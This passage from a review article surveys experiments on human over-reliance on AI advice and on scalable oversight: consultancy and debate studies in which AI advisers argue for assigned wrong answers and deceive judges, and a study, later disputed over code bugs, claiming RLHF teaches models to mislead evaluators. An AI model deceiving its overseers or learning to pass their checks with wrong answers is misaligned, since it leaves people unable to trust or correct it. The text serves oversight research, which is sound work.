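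Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, mainly because the AI was right for three quarters of the cars, so following it more often led to more correct decisions. If it had been right for only half of the cars, the same rates of following it would have produced a gain of about 1 point. Participants in the best group made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict from the AI.

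Showing the separate verdicts made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The effect appeared when the verdict from the photographs matched the one from the technical details, which participants seem to have taken as confirmation. But Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. Participants had no way to know this, and outside the experiment, two independent assessments are often more reliable when they agree.

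Participants could see when the AI's verdicts contradicted each other, a plain sign that something might be wrong, but they did not become more critical, and their decisions changed little.

These results fit those from the hiring task, where highlighted words and coloured bars did not stop participants from adopting the software's errors. An explanation helps only readers who can find the flaw in it, and it gives other readers another reason to agree.

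### AI literacy and nudges

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), high school seniors solved mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Some had first read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate.

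In an online programming experiment, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*) gave participants good or bad advice from an AI. Participants with higher AI literacy took less of both kinds of advice, especially the bad. This looks like a mixture of better detection of bad advice and a general reluctance to rely on AI.

Leffrang and colleagues' registered plan describes the errors a coding assistant can make when it cannot see a data file. It has to guess the column names and may suggest plausible ones that do not exist. Someone who understands this knows to check the column names, which could explain why literate participants were particularly wary of the bad advice. But participants already differed in literacy before the study, and the literate ones may also have been better programmers, who would have caught the errors anyway and needed the good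 advice less.

In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, planted errors lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians. Their second trial tests behavioral nudges, which are small changes in presentation that steer people's attention without restricting their choices. It involves 72 physicians using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The nudges would count as improving detection only if physicians scored higher on cases with faulty recommendations and no lower on cases with sound ones.

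### When people learn the error itself

Using an AI without feedback can teach people something worse than misplaced trust. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants diagnose an imaginary disease from pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended on which color was more common. A simulated AI, not a chatbot, gave advice on 60 samples and made systematic errors. Participants then classified 25 more samples alone.

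These errors were easy to see by looking at the picture. In the third experiment, participants without an AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the AI's advice was wrong. Those with the AI misclassified 35% of them, or 32% if they had read a general warning about AI errors and bias. The warning prevented about a tenth of the additional misclassifications.

Earlier work by the same researchers had shown that people go on making a biased AI's characteristic mistake after they stop using it. They had adopted its way of judging, as well as failing to become suspicious of it. Warnings helped somewhat. In the first experiment, participants who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors and picked up less of its bias than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a general warning also reduced the bias that participants carried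 over.

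## Judging an adviser who knows more than the judge

In most of the experiments so far, participants could have worked out the answer themselves, as the investors could have with a line of arithmetic. People who supervise a more capable AI system often can't, because the system may know things that they don't. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they study it by having an adviser read a text that the participant, called the judge, never sees. The experimenter assigns the adviser either the right or the wrong answer to a question about the text, with equal probability, and the judge questions the adviser before choosing an answer.

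Researchers call this design "consultancy" and usually compare it with debate, in which two advisers who have both read the text argue for opposite answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, an adviser who faces an equally capable opponent should do best by telling the truth.

### Debaters who had read the story

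Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. General knowledge didn't help because the stories were invented, and in 91% of the debates the judge started out 45% to 55% confident in each answer.

Nineteen people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, served as both advisers and judges. The advisers' only expertise was that they had read the story, but most participants had experience of competitive debating. Advisers could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so nobody could pass off an invented one. The judge decided when to stop and lost a small part of her score for each extra round.

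Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for one answer (p = .04). These lone advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer. The 74% average implies that judges believed them about 88% of the time when they argued for the right one.

A judge who guessed would have chosen the wrong answer 50% of the time, so judges with a wrong adviser do not seem to have done worse than they would have with no adviser. One reason may be that the judges knew the adviser might be lying, whereas the students who talked to GPT-4.5 could not tell error from deceit. But the 40% figure comes from only about 50 conversations.

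GPT-4 was even worse than human advisers at deceiving judges, who followed 74% of its right answers and only 13% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with about 1.4 for human advisers, a difference well within the margin of error. The criterion differed more clearly, at 0.2 for GPT-4 and −0.5 for people, so judges were more reluctant to believe GPT-4 whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4 gave fewer than half as many new quotations as people did, and Michael and colleagues suspect that its clumsy lies gave it away. GPT-5, a newer model, lied more successfully, getting people to adopt 63% of its wrong answers in the conversations about reasoning questions.

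### Models selected for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories but made the model argue more persuasively. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which had not read the story, picked the most persuasive one. Judges either asked questions themselves or read a finished transcript.

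In 953 judgments on 47 questions, the 21 judges were right 88% of the time with two advisers and 78% with one. On another set of questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

Judges with a single adviser averaged 78% accuracy, and they did worse when the adviser was wrong than when it was right. Their accuracy with a right adviser cannot have exceeded 100%, so they adopted between 22% and 44% of the wrong answers. Without advice, they would have chosen about 40% of those answers. As with the human debaters, wrong advice seems to have done little harm compared with no advice.

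Khan and colleagues also found that, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, more persuasive advisers made judgments less accurate when they argued alone and more accurate when they faced an opponent. The results with human judges suggest the same pattern. When weaker models gave the advice, the judges' accuracy depended less on whether a single adviser was right or wrong, and debates led to the right answer less often.

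### Comparing human and model advisers

The 74% for human advisers and the 78% for GPT-4 Turbo are not enough to conclude that people are better at deceiving judges, because the two studies used different methods. Khan and colleagues trained and screened their judges, fixed the number of rounds and did not reveal the answers during the test. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop and told them the right answer after each session. The questions also differed, and only Khan and colleagues selected the model's most persuasive arguments.

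The comparison between people and GPT-4 within the earlier study is fairer but imperfect. Michael and colleagues introduced GPT-4 partway through, while the group of participants was changing, and say that better instructions might have made it more capable. Neither study used professionals answering questions in their own field, so neither shows whether judges adopt more errors from a model than from a real expert.

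### Judges recruited online

Two later experiments used claims about the real world and judges recruited online, and a single adviser helped those judges much less. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The adviser, GPT-4o, could cite reference sources. Judges gave an answer, questioned the adviser over three rounds, and answered again.

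Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. Before talking to the single adviser, judges agreed with 62% of the right answers it went on to defend and 39% of the wrong ones. Afterwards, they agreed with 84% and 63%. Agreement rose by about the same amount in both cases, and judges became little better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ went from about 0.6 to 0.7). Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it.

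This was real harm, unlike in the experiments with stories. A wrong adviser reduced accuracy from 61% to 37%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relied on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, knowing more than most people about ten scientific and technological developments, instead of giving the adviser a hidden text. One pair of statements, for example, was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. The whole project had 507 participants, and each judged one debate or consultancy.

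Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. Each group also had fewer than 100 judges, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Still, neither experiment found any overall benefit from a single adviser who was wrong half the time.

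### What a second adviser changes

The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in the experiments that allow a comparison between single advisers who were right and those who were wrong. The ranges for GPT-4 Turbo show the lowest and highest values consistent with its average.

| Experiment | Adviser | One adviser, arguing for the right answer | One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | Two advisers |
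| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 88% | 60% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78–100% | 56–78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 84% | 37% | 70% |

A second adviser helped judges a great deal when a single adviser would have been wrong, except with GPT-4, which lied unconvincingly. But a second adviser can also make judges doubt a right answer. In Rahman's experiment, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing only the case for the right answer, and 70% after hearing both sides.

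Debate therefore looks best when a single adviser is wrong half the time. If judges kept following advice at the same rates, those in Rahman's experiment would do better with one adviser than with two once the single adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. For Michael's human advisers, the threshold is about 86%.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic case by giving 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it, which made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but no more accurate overall. That trade-off might suit someone checking an AI system for rare but serious errors more than someone who just wants the best answer to an everyday question.

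Rhetorical skill can also win debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Gefei Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu of the quiz experiment), 369 people read debates about detective stories they had not seen in full. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or to exploit people's tendency to stick to the first thing they hear.

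These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and put none of them off, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. They also left the opponent's arguments unchanged, and the effects might partly cancel out if both sides used the same tricks.

Adding judges may also help. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgments of the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to 95–98%. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, groups that voted after a debate reached 62.5% accuracy, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy.

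### Quotations and time

Quotations help a judge, but they can't make a lone adviser trustworthy. Khan and colleagues tested quotations with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It was least accurate when advisers could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Most of the human judges who gave feedback also said they relied mainly on quotations.

A genuine quotation can still mislead because of what the adviser leaves out. In 74% of the mistakes Khan's judges made with a single adviser, they had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was wrong. They had believed an adviser who offered no plausible evidence in only 14%. A judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. The investors had a similar problem with true but one-sided statements about fees.

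A second adviser can supply the missing passage, but doesn't always. When judges decided wrongly after a debate, the adviser with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of cases.

The benefit of more conversation is less clear. In a quarter of the mistaken judgments in Michael's debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either adviser could answer the other. Yet Khan's judges were equally accurate whether they took part in a debate or only read it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on factual questions and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with a model were less likely to be right. These people may have talked longer about questions they found difficult.

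### Training on human approval

An adviser can also learn to mislead without being told to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training may reward the model for giving such answers.

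Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people evaluate answers from small models before and after such training. The errors were the models' own and were not planted. For reading questions, 35 evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers and how often their verdicts were mistaken overall.

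| Task and training | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but their errors became harder to catch. Some answers to reading questions included invented statistics, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When models were trained on correctness instead, their errors misled evaluators far less often.

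In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original study's code that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward tricks. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

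The bugs affected how the models learned, so the evaluators' error rates still show that people can accept most of a model's wrong answers even when they have the source text, but are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces answers that mislead people this way. Having the text was of limited use to the evaluators, since a typical passage was far too long to read in three minutes.

### Trained judges and ordinary users

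The most encouraging results come from people with unusual preparation. Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour, gave them 24 practice questions with the correct answers, and used another 24 to narrow the group from 30 to 21. The judges then spent an hour or two learning to match their confidence to their accuracy. Michael's judges included competitive debaters who also played the adviser, so they knew from experience how an adviser might hide evidence. Few people who ask a chatbot for advice have prepared like this, or expect it to argue for a falsehood half the time.

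The weaker results with judges recruited online fit this objection but do not prove it, because the studies also differed in other ways. Rahman's judges already had opinions about COVID-19, whereas the story judges had no prior opinions about the stories and knew which quotations were genuine. Nobody has given the same conversations to trained and untrained judges, so the effect of training is unknown.

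Ordinary users can look things up, which gives them an advantage over judges who cannot see the text. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research GPT-4's answers online, with or without GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones.
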